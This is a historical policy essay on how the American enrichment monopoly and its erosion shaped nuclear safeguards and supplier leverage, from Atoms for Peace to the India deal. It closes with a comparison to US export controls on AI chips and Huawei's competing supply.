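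David Elliott of the National Security Council staff called the affair a "debacle" in a memorandum on the government's review of enrichment policy (Elliott, in *NSSM 209*). That review, the NSSM 209 Study Group's *U.S. Policy on Enriched Uranium*, found that the gap in contracting was pushing foreign customers to seek other suppliers and to start or expand their own enrichment projects. It also said that being an attractive supplier had given the United States the leverage to obtain safeguards, and that the need for regular refuelling helped to enforce them. Even reactors built by other countries came under US conditions if they used American fuel.

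Urenco dates from 1970 and the French study group from 1972, so American policy did not create the European enrichers, but it gave their customers a better reason to sign. Neff and Jacoby write that the changes damaged confidence in the United States as a long-term supplier. Foreign reactor makers suspected that Washington was trying to push utilities into ordering American reactors, or to tie up demand before the new plants could compete for it. Neff and Jacoby think domestic aims explain the policy better. But buyers had to act on their suspicions. By the end of 1976 Japan, which had lost six places in the queue, was Eurodif's largest outside customer.

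The US government had turned customers away in 1974 to ration enrichment capacity, but the expected shortage never came. Utilities cancelled or postponed reactors, and by the 1980 financial year the government planned to produce only 10.5 million SWU in plants that could make more than 20 million.

### The plant that only Iran would back

Since 1971, the Nixon administration had wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plant. Only Uranium Enrichment Associates, a group led by the engineering company Bechtel, pursued this seriously. It planned a diffusion plant with a capacity of 9 million SWU a year, enough for about 77 large reactors, at a cost of nearly $3 billion in 1974 dollars. Two of the group's three original members had dropped out by early 1975, mainly for financial reasons.

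The group also had trouble finding customers. In an August memorandum to the President, *Endorsement of present policy to move responsibility for future uranium enrichment capacity*, Zarb (1974) noted that private suppliers' terms looked less attractive to buyers. Many American utilities were reluctant to accept them, and foreign customers did not want to commit before the Americans did.

The group turned to foreign governments and companies for as much as 60% of the investment. Each investor would have to buy a share of the output equal to its share of the investment. In December 1974 the group hoped that Japan would take 25 to 30%, West Germany and France about 12%, and Iran about 10%, which was roughly what Iran's planned reactors would need. After weeks of negotiation only Iran was willing to sign, and it offered to raise its share to 30%.

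Elliott warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger about accepting Iran's investment in *Iranian Investment in U.S. Uranium Enrichment*. A 30% share would give Iran 2.7 million SWU a year, enough for about 23 large reactors and far more than it needed. That share and Iran's stake in a second plant that the Eurodif partners were planning would together let it export more enrichment than the Soviet Union, possibly to countries that the United States would not supply. Congress was already uneasy about nuclear sales to the Middle East and might reject the agreement for cooperation that any nuclear trade with Iran required. But turning Iran down would seriously set back a project that the government had spent years encouraging.

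To keep its place in the market, the United States was considering creating another exporter, which would have its own views about whom to supply. The plan was also a large departure from the 1950s, when American officials tried to keep all enrichment capacity in American hands, although the Iranians would have had no access to the secret technology.

The foreign investment never materialised. In April 1976 Congress was still considering whether to allow a commercial diffusion plant, authorise a government one, or do both, according to the White House's *Weekly Domestic Activities Report for the President* (1976). SIPRI says no private plant followed because slower growth in nuclear power made the investment look too risky, and because the government had second thoughts, after India's nuclear test of 1974, about putting such a sensitive technology in private hands.

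### The American share of the market

The table combines several measures because no single set of figures covers the whole decline. The entries for 1976 and 1982 compare American capacity with the capacity that Urenco, Eurodif, the Soviet Union and a small Brazilian plant were expected to make available to buyers outside the Soviet bloc. Those for the 1980s and later are approximate.

| Date | American share | What it measures |
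|---|---:|---|
| 1960s | Nearly all | Enrichment sold outside the Soviet bloc |
| 1976 | 97% | Capacity available outside the Soviet bloc |
| 1979 | About 90% | Demand met outside the centrally planned economies |
| 1982 | 63% | The same measure as 1976, on plans made in the mid-1970s |
| Mid-1980s | About half | Sales outside the Soviet bloc |
| Late 1990s | About 40% | Sales worldwide |
| Early 2020s | Less than 10% | World capacity located in the United States |

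The US share of sales fell more slowly than the US share of capacity because contracts were long. Customers who had signed in 1973 and 1974 were still taking American fuel years after they had found other suppliers for their later needs. In 1979, a government that judged its leverage by current sales alone would have overestimated it, because much of the new business was already going elsewhere.

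The United States then lost its own enrichment capacity. The diffusion plants used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges, and the government closed Oak Ridge in 1985. USEC, a company created to take over the business, became private in 1998 and closed Portsmouth in 2001 and Paducah in 2013. Under a 1993 agreement, it also sold fuel made by diluting uranium from Russian nuclear weapons. This fuel supplied roughly half of American nuclear power for much of the next twenty years. The only large commercial enrichment plant now operating in the United States, at Eunice in New Mexico, belongs to Urenco.

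Russia now has more than two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity. In 2023 it supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that American power companies bought, and other foreign countries supplied much of the rest. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the ban took effect that August.

The law allows waivers until the end of 2027 if a reactor operator has no other viable source of fuel or the import is in the national interest. It caps imports under these waivers at about 477 tonnes for 2024, falling to 459 tonnes in 2027. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its own exports to the United States, also with exceptions. The United States had once supplied nearly every country outside the Soviet bloc, but it could not immediately do without Russian fuel, despite a strong political reason to stop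 buying it.

### What the new sellers asked for

The spread of enrichment could weaken inspection, because countries with their own plants might stop accepting inspectors or sell fuel to others with looser inspection requirements.

The first did not happen with Urenco. West Germany and the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons and had accepted safeguards on all their civilian nuclear activities, including enrichment. SIPRI reports that by 1980 the only experience of safeguarding an enrichment plant came from Euratom's inspections at Urenco. No inspector had been inside the diffusion plants of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France.

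This is better evidence against the monopoly explanation than anything from the 1950s, because the Dutch and the Germans were acquiring their own source of enriched uranium and still let inspectors into the plant that made it. It is not a perfect test, since they had made their commitments while they depended on American fuel, and West Germany also depended on American troops. Neighbouring countries would hardly have tolerated an uninspected German enrichment plant anyway.

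The terms for outside customers varied more. By 1979 the United States was demanding full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, and a veto over the reprocessing of its fuel. The Soviet Union generally required full-scope safeguards too. France, West Germany and Eurodif asked for safeguards only on what they supplied, and their conditions on plutonium seem to have been limited to approving where the buyer stored or sent it.

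The difference over safeguards mattered a great deal to countries such as Brazil, India and Pakistan that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but hardly at all to treaty members without nuclear weapons, which had already accepted full-scope safeguards.

The European terms were more lenient than the American terms of 1979 but much the same as those of 1965, except that the supplier had less say over reprocessing. Neff and Jacoby note that European attitudes closely resembled American policy of the twenty years after Atoms for Peace. Competition therefore did not push inspection much below the level that buyers had accepted under the monopoly, but it did make it harder for the United States to raise that level on its own. A buyer that disliked the new American demands could now compare them with Eurodif's, so Washington could ask for stricter terms than Eurodif's only as far as the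 lower American price made up for them.

Urenco's sale to Brazil shows that some of the power the United States lost passed to the Netherlands, a partner in Urenco. Urenco had agreed to supply 2 million SWU for the reactors that West Germany was selling to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dutch parliament objected and wanted strict safeguards on deliveries to countries outside the treaty, based on international plutonium-storage rules that did not yet exist. If the rules were not ready before the first delivery, the Dutch wanted a special agreement with Brazil.

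West Germany and Britain were not eager to negotiate one, but they could not outvote the Dutch because each partner had a veto. The dispute was still unsettled in 1979, when Neff and Jacoby described it and concluded that Urenco would find it very difficult to sell on looser conditions than the United States and the Soviet Union. The Netherlands, a small country with no nuclear weapons, was now using its one-third share in Urenco to argue over the inspection terms for a sale between two much larger countries. It could never have done this while the United States was the only seller.

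That influence depended on Urenco's structure, which Eurodif did not share. Eurodif's partners had ordered far more enrichment than they needed, and Neff and Jacoby calculated that the surplus could supply several countries with small nuclear programmes, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. With uranium from France, Niger, Gabon or South Africa, such a country could have fuelled its reactors without accepting either full-scope safeguards or an American veto on reprocessing. West Germany and Japan had nuclear programmes too large for this, and they also had to buy uranium from Canada or Australia.

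Buyers who badly wanted to escape the stricter conditions should have been willing to pay more for uranium without them. Neff and Jacoby looked into rumours that some were doing so to avoid a reprocessing veto, but found no evidence. African uranium, which carried fewer conditions, seemed if anything to be cheaper than Canadian or American uranium.

This suggests that most buyers did not mind the conditions enough to pay much to avoid them, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Until Eurodif opened in 1979, nearly all of that African uranium had to pass through an American or Soviet enrichment plant, where it became subject to the enricher's conditions. Buyers therefore had little reason to pay more for uranium that came from the mine without conditions.

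## After the monopoly: India, South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil

India objected to safeguards more openly than any other large buyer, yet it accepted them at its first nuclear power station. A few years earlier, it had acquired a research reactor that came with almost no controls. The two deals are useful to compare because the same government agreed to both and disliked inspection equally each time.

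### India's two bargains

Canada supplied the research reactor, CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but admitted no inspectors. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and described the test as peaceful.

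The power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, had two American light-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1971) reproduces the terms that India and the United States signed in August 1963. The United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for thirty years, up to a net 14,500 kg of U-235. India would run the station only on that uranium and on plutonium made from it. American officials could visit the station, and any Indian plant handling its fuel, and take their own measurements.

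In the agreement, India stated that it accepted safeguards on the reactors themselves only because they would run entirely on American fuel, so safeguards on the fuel would cover them anyway. This supports the fuel explanation more directly than anything in the 1955 agreements. But the statement was also a legal position, because India did not want to concede that buying equipment was enough to bring in inspectors. The same sentence of the agreement records that the United States disagreed.

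Sarkar (2013), in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a history of Indo-French nuclear relations, finds that in 1961 and 1962 India also explored buying a natural-uranium reactor from France without safeguards. It chose the American reactors because the Export-Import Bank offered an attractive loan. In the earlier inequality, the loan raised the value of the American offer above that of an alternative with no inspection burden. India came to depend on American enriched uranium because it had taken the American reactors, so the fuel monopoly can hardly have drawn it into the deal.

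India also accepted safeguards on its next power reactors, Canadian heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, although they burned natural uranium. This further weakens the comparison between Tarapur and CIRUS. Western suppliers had begun to coordinate their conditions after Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, so part of the difference between the two comes from when each deal was made rather than the type of fuel.

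The United States also made inspection at Tarapur easier to accept. The agreement called it an exchange of visits, and American officials promised to limit their access to what verification required. India could withdraw material from safeguards if it substituted an equal amount of the same type. If the two governments could not agree on terms for handing inspection over to the IAEA, the United States could end the agreement only if its other partners had widely accepted IAEA inspection or similar provisions. India was evidently concerned about being singled out as well as being inspected.

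### Who could hold Tarapur hostage

The 1974 test did not use Tarapur's fuel, and the United States kept supplying the station but obtained an explicit Indian commitment to use the fuel only for the station's needs. Washington had warned India in 1970 that American material must not go into any nuclear explosive, but it did not protest about the American heavy water in the CIRUS reactor, according to Senator Abraham Ribicoff in the U.S. Senate committee hearing record *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980).

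Congress was less forgiving and passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period, the act required countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept full-scope safeguards if they wanted American nuclear exports. India refused, saying it would open all its nuclear plants to inspection only when every other country did so, including those with nuclear weapons.

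By June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent body that licensed fuel exports, had refused two applications to ship a total of about 38 tons of fuel to Tarapur because India did not meet the new condition. Carter overruled the commission. Congress could stop him only if both houses objected. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted to allow them.

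The hearings show how far the advantage had shifted to the buyer. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, testified that India considered itself bound by the 1963 agreement only while the United States kept supplying fuel. If supply stopped, India might reprocess the spent fuel, leave the safeguards agreement or ignore the American veto on other uses. He added that the Soviet Union might well replace the United States as the supplier. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who opposed India's position, called the plutonium in the spent fuel "a kind of hostage".

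Rowen put the amount of plutonium at more than 1,000 kg. That would be enough for about a hundred bombs on the Canadian assumption of 10 kg each, although plutonium from power-reactor fuel is harder to use in weapons than plutonium made for the purpose. The United States had obtained inspection of this material by supplying fuel, but every delivery added to the stock that India might release from inspection if deliveries stopped. Washington could still threaten to cut off supply, but doing so would endanger the safeguards that the supply was meant to secure.

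India's needs were also too small to give the United States much power once other enrichers had capacity to sell, because almost any established enricher could have met them. At the rate used earlier for large reactors, a 380-megawatt station needs about 44,000 SWU a year, less than 2% of what the Soviet Union was scheduled to deliver to Western Europe in the peak years.

France took over the supply of fuel to Tarapur in 1982, with American consent. It kept the existing safeguards and did not require India to open its other plants. The table shows what happened to inspection at Tarapur as the plant's circumstances changed.

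| Change | Fuel supplier | Safeguards at Tarapur |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 agreement | United States | American access to the station and its fuel |
| 1971 agreement | United States | The IAEA takes over inspection |
| 1974 test | United States | IAEA inspection continues; India makes a further promise about use |
| 1982 settlement | France | IAEA inspection and the 1963 promises continue |
| 1993 expiry of the 1963 agreement | China from 1995, Russia from 2001 | IAEA inspection continues under a new agreement of 1994 |
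| 2009 safeguards agreement | Open to several countries | IAEA inspection becomes part of a system covering India's civilian reactors |

India had said that its obligations would end when American fuel supplies did, but it kept the Tarapur station under inspection after those supplies stopped. It continued to do so after the agreement expired in 1993, although Rowen had warned that the United States would then have no rights over the spent fuel. Inspection at Tarapur therefore did not depend on a US monopoly. It may still have depended on imported fuel, because India did not enrich uranium on the scale the station needed, and none of the replacement suppliers offered to fuel it without inspection.

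A letter about another French deal suggests that even a government that disliked inspection could have a further reason to accept it if its neighbour had to accept it too. After India's 1974 test, France tightened the terms of its help with an Indian fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fissile material than it uses. Dwarka Nath Chatterjee, India's ambassador in Paris, advised his government in June 1975 to agree to strict safeguards. As Sarkar recounts, Chatterjee thought that lax terms for India would lead to lax terms for the reprocessing plant that France was selling to Pakistan.

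### The American conditions of 1978

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required much more of buyers than Atoms for Peace had. They had to accept full-scope safeguards, and they needed American consent to reprocess American fuel or transfer it to another country. Many agreements already gave the United States some of these rights, but the Act made them conditions of export.

For new agreements, Congress wanted to extend the veto over reprocessing to any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor. A buyer that filled such a reactor with French or Soviet fuel would still need American permission to extract the plutonium. This wider veto mattered more as other countries began to sell enrichment. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) argues that Congress intended the government to secure these consent rights and not to give them away for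 long periods.

The Act also required the President to renegotiate existing agreements. SIPRI gives a two-year period for this, but GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) states that Congress set no deadline for finishing. The Act did set a time limit for accepting full-scope safeguards. A government that had not accepted them could not normally get an export licence if the exporter applied more than 18 months after the Act became law, or if the first shipment was due after 24 months. The President could waive this rule, subject to Congress.

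When the Act passed, the United States had agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA. Officials began with the partners most likely to agree, hoping that early successes would strengthen their bargaining position with the rest. By January 1981 they had revised only their agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. Seventeen countries still had unrevised agreements. Of these, Norway had initialled a draft, and Finland, Japan and Sweden were negotiating.

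The early acceptances are weak evidence of how much leverage American fuel provided. Australia and Canada were uranium exporters with similar policies, and they insisted on matching rights over the uranium they sold to the United States. Indonesia had a very small nuclear programme. Peru and Morocco, which had no previous agreements, accepted the new terms, but Israel declined to conclude an agreement after Washington revised a draft initialled in 1976.

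Inspection was not the main reason for the refusals. GAO reports that 12 of the countries with unrevised agreements already had full-scope safeguards in practice and had given the United States consent rights over transfers, reprocessing or both. Several governments wanted to know how Washington would use its veto over reprocessing before they extended it. Others objected to one country rewriting the rules for everyone. Many governments that readily admitted inspectors were reluctant to let the United States decide what they did with their spent fuel.

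### Euratom's refusal

Euratom had the most to lose from the new conditions, because its agreements with the United States did not give Washington a general veto over reprocessing. The Act banned exports to any partner that did not grant this veto. Congress offered Euratom an exemption until March 1980, renewable each year, if it agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to it stopped.

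In July 1978 Euratom agreed to "discuss" the agreements, but it would not talk about reprocessing until an international study of it had finished. The United States accepted that and resumed exports. Because of the flywheel effect, a stoppage of a few months put little pressure on Euratom's members, though it did give them a grievance.

The study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, brought together 46 countries and five international organisations between 1978 and 1980. American officials wanted it to show that commercial reprocessing was dangerous and uneconomic. Other governments emphasised secure fuel supplies and argued that the energy benefits could justify some proliferation risk. After the study ended, Euratom still did not open any talks that it regarded as negotiations, and the President extended Euratom's exemption in 1980 and 1981.

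A new agreement came only in the mid-1990s. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) found that the text met the legal requirements for American approval of reprocessing and transfers. The agreement also gave Euratom advance, long-term consent to reprocess, which the United States could suspend. Washington thus obtained the legal right it had sought since 1978 while allowing the Europeans to carry on reprocessing. By then Urenco and Eurodif had been large sellers for years, so the settlement reflects compromise between trading partners much more than dependence on American enrichment.

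### What the new terms did to confidence

Congress had expected reliable fuel to make the stricter terms attractive. The Act promised a dependable supply to countries with sound non-proliferation policies, and the government planned more enrichment capacity to back the promise. GAO found by 1981 that the assurances either offered other countries little incentive or had not materialised. It expected a worldwide surplus of enrichment in the mid-1980s, and buyers have little reason to accept stricter terms for guaranteed supply during a surplus.

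Foreign buyers worried more about American politics than about American capacity. An export licence could depend on several departments, an independent commission, the President and both houses of Congress. Officials issued licences for minor items, about 85% of the total, on time, but missed the time limits for the vast majority of major exports. Governments also feared that Congress would add further conditions.

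Canada did this too. In 1977 it withheld uranium it had already contracted to sell to Japan and others. Neff and Jacoby warned that stricter conditions could backfire, because a buyer that doubted its fuel supply had more reason to build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant, which was what suppliers most wanted to prevent.

The damage is hard to measure. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found little evidence that American companies had lost export sales because of the Act itself, since price, technology and politics also influenced buyers. But earlier American restrictions had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. By 1981 the expected rush to build enrichment and reprocessing plants had slowed somewhat, though GAO could not tell how much American policy had contributed.

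### Two buyers yielded and two did not

In the disputes of 1975 and 1976, the United States demanded more than inspection. France and West Germany were selling plants that could make weapons material, and they required IAEA safeguards on them. Washington had decided that safeguards were not enough, because a government with such a plant could expel the inspectors and soon have material for a bomb.

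West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil eight reactors, along with plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing. France contracted to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan and gave Taiwan an option on one. The United States first asked the sellers to withdraw. When they resisted, it also pressured the buyers.

| Buyer | Fuel for its first power reactor | American military protection | Outcome |
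|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American enriched uranium | Defence treaty and troops | Cancelled in January 1976 |
| Taiwan | American enriched uranium | Defence treaty | Gave up the French plant |
| Pakistan | Natural uranium | Much weaker alliance | Refused to cancel; France withdrew in 1978 |
| Brazil | American enriched uranium | No comparable dependence | Kept the West German deal |

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for both fuel and protection, and Pakistan relied on it much less for either, so those three cases cannot show which kind of dependence mattered more. Brazil is more informative because it needed American fuel for its first power station and still refused to give up such a plant. It had reason to doubt that supply, because the AEC had made its contracts for later reactors conditional in 1974. It also had the prospect of another supplier, because Urenco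 agreed to provide fuel for the reactors Brazil was buying from West Germany. Brazil's resistance suggests that dependence on American fuel was not enough to make a country give up such a plant, at least once a second supplier was available.

The United States could combine several kinds of pressure on South Korea. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* set out the position for Secretary of State Kissinger in 1975. The Export-Import Bank was considering a loan for South Korea's second American reactor, Kori-2, and Kori-1 still needed a licence for a final shipment. Washington also claimed that its agreement for cooperation gave it an effective veto over reprocessing fuel from American-built reactors.

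South Korea had little support from its other suppliers against American pressure. It could not easily avoid that pressure by buying a different type of reactor, because Canada, which was selling it a reactor that ran on natural uranium, might make the sale conditional on South Korea giving up reprocessing. France told the Americans that it would not object to the cancellation of its contract with South Korea if someone repaid the French contractor about $4 million.

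Seoul still refused at first. Records published by the National Security Archive show that on 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for study and research, and pointed out that Japan was doing the same. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, as quoted in The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Japan also depended heavily on American fuel, but the United States did not demand that it cancel its French-built reprocessing plant. So although the United States had similar power over both countries as a fuel supplier, its demands varied with the military risk it saw.

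In December South Korea asked what nuclear help it would receive if it cancelled the reprocessing plant. President Park ended the talks with France the next month to avoid friction in the American alliance, according to a CIA report described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive says that American officials had suspected South Korea was partly bluffing. Seoul may therefore have valued the plant less than its refusals implied, which would have made it easier to give up. South Korea's power stations also did not need reprocessing for at least several years.

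Scholars disagree about which kind of dependence on the United States mattered most. SIPRI attributes the South Korean and Taiwanese cancellations to heavy dependence on the United States for security. The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka, in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), gives more weight to allies' economic and technological dependence in American efforts to stop nuclear programmes already under way. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions mainly deterred dependent countries from starting weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead anyway were the least vulnerable to pressure.

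Lanoszka's argument is compatible with fuel having mattered, but fuel was only part of the technological reliance he describes. Lodal and Elliott listed credit, reactor exports, Canadian cooperation and rights over fuel among the sources of leverage over South Korea. They also criticised the State Department for assuming that it could separate the reprocessing dispute from the defence relationship. The South Korean papers are good evidence that a combination of pressures worked, but they do little to show that any one of them would have worked alone.

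The outcome in Pakistan depended on France, the seller. Pakistan signed a contract with a French company in December 1974 for a plant to separate plutonium, and accepted IAEA safeguards on it in March 1976. The French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, rejected American objections as an intrusion on French sovereignty. After he left office that August, President Giscard d'Estaing had more freedom to tighten export policy. In 1978 France proposed a modified plant that would not separate pure plutonium. Pakistan was not interested, and France ended its help without publicly announcing the cancellation because it feared a backlash at home.

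Stopping the French plant did not stop Pakistan's weapons programme, because Pakistan was also building centrifuges that could make bomb material, using designs taken from Urenco. American fuel had never given Washington much control over Pakistan's power programme, and as enrichment technology spread, controlling reprocessing plants became less useful too.

### What replaced a single supplier

The disputes over these plants persuaded the main exporters that they needed common rules. Seven countries met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Another eight joined in 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) explains that India's test had prompted the United States to organise the group. It later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

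The members agreed on voluntary export guidelines in 1976 and published them in 1978. Under the guidelines, members would require safeguards on the nuclear goods they sold and a promise from buyers not to use them in explosives, and would be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France and West Germany stopped offering new reprocessing plants but exempted the sales they had already agreed. The group did not require full-scope safeguards, so its rules remained weaker than American law.

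The guidelines were still a partial substitute for monopoly, because a second seller with similar conditions takes little leverage away from the first. But they could support American demands only as far as all the sellers agreed. Lodal and Elliott had already warned in 1975 that South Korea might later buy a reprocessing plant from another supplier under looser rules than the United States wanted.

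The Non-Proliferation Treaty tied inspection to membership instead of to fuel purchases. By 1981 it had 112 members without nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Brazil and Israel had not joined, and they were among the countries the suppliers most wanted to influence. The treaty worked best as a substitute for the suppliers' leverage in countries that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

The American monopoly probably helped make both arrangements possible. Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the 1960s, while the monopoly still held. Many governments that joined had already admitted inspectors to reactors running on American fuel, and the IAEA had gained its early experience at those reactors. If Britain or France had spent the previous decade selling large amounts of uninspected enriched uranium, countries such as Japan and West Germany would have had more to give up by joining.

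But the monopoly cannot explain why the rules lasted and grew stricter after it ended. Twelve more countries ratified the treaty between 1978 and 1981, while new enrichers were taking American customers. The Soviet Union supported tight controls for its own reasons, and Canada had imposed safeguards without a monopoly on enriched uranium. In 1978 the United States alone demanded full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, with limited success. The suppliers stopped meeting after that year, and a conference of treaty members in 1980 declined to endorse the condition. The other main suppliers adopted it in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, although the US share of the enrichment market was by then much smaller than in 1978.

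India then showed the strength and the limits of the suppliers' combined position. India was short of uranium, and the suppliers' common rule closed most of the world market to it. In 2005 President Bush proposed to reopen civilian nuclear trade, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from full-scope safeguards. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under permanent inspection. Its safeguards agreement, reproduced by Assam Times, calls access to fuel from companies in several nations an "essential basis" of India's consent. It also allows India to take unspecified corrective measures if foreign supplies fail.

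In exchange for fuel, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors to inspectors, including eight that it would otherwise have kept closed to them, and the suppliers gave up their demand to inspect the rest. This was a clearer exchange of fuel for inspection than most of the agreements from the monopoly years, and India made it with a group of competing sellers. The terms were also better for the buyer. According to NTI, the United States gave India advance consent in 2010 to reprocess American-origin fuel, which only Japan and Euratom's members had previously received. Imported uranium also left India free to use more of its own for weapons.

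## US AI chips: the conditions of sale and the growth of other supply

The US government owned the plants that enriched its uranium. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, but much of the manufacturing is done abroad. Nvidia, the largest designer, has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the fast memory used with the processors comes from South Korea. The US government can still set conditions of sale because its export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

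Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion, most of it from data centres. Its main competitors outside China are also American. AMD sells similar chips, while Google and Amazon design their own and mostly rent them out. A buyer that leaves Nvidia for one of these companies is still subject to the same US export rules. Buyers can avoid those rules only by turning to Chinese suppliers, so the strength of the American position depends on what those suppliers can make and deliver.

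### What China can make

US export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The table compares the H200 with other Nvidia chips and with two from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. The figures for the Ascend 910C are approximate, and those for the 950PR come from Huawei's September 2025 announcement.

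| Chip | Designer | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | Nvidia | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 8,000 | 1.6 |

On paper, the 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's processing performance and a third of the B200's. The 950PR scores lower than the 910C on this measure, but it can use compact number formats that make trained AI models cheaper to run.

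Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and outperforms an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but it uses about four times as much electricity. That matters less to buyers in China, which has plenty of power, than it would to many foreign buyers.

Huawei has trouble making enough chips. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. SMIC, China's main contract manufacturer, has to use older machines, which need more steps and produce more defective chips. In December 2025, press reports described a Chinese prototype that could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Memory is a second bottleneck, because the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Huawei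 says it has developed its own.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards among the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. It put Nvidia's share at 55% and the combined share of Chinese designers at 41%. Some of the Huawei cards probably contained processors that TSMC had made before it stopped supplying an intermediary in 2024, so shipments may overstate what China could manufacture by itself.

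Huawei planned to ship more chips in 2026, with a reported target of about 750,000 for the 950PR alone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, its chips would supply only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5% in 2025. McGuire was arguing for strict export controls, but the decline he predicted is plausible because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and TSMC could make many more of them.

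Huawei has had few AI chips to spare for export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day. That summer Huawei was reportedly offering older chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities of a few thousand, and the Emirates showed little interest. These offers show that Huawei wanted foreign customers, but they are poor evidence that it could supply large ones.

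### From worldwide tiers to named countries

The broadest set of American conditions, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took full effect. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200.

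Companies could avoid the caps by accepting American supervision. An approved cloud company from a top-tier country could build data centres in capped countries if it met security and reporting standards, kept at least three-quarters of its computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence.

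The caps annoyed friendly governments as well as Nvidia. Seventeen members of the European Union were outside the top tier, and the European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules that eventually replaced it. While dropping this condition on American chips, Washington tried to make the main alternative, Huawei's Ascend chips, riskier to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, warned the same month that using Ascend chips could break American law because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them.

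Worldwide licensing came up again in March 2026, when press reports described a draft rule that would have required American approval for nearly all exports of AI chips. Small orders would have needed only a simple review. Buyers of larger clusters might have had to disclose their business or let American officials visit. For orders of more than about 200,000 of the newest chips, the buyer's government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

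The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower. Morrison Foerster explain that it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government thinks chips might be diverted through them. Sales in those five countries to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore buy chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs.

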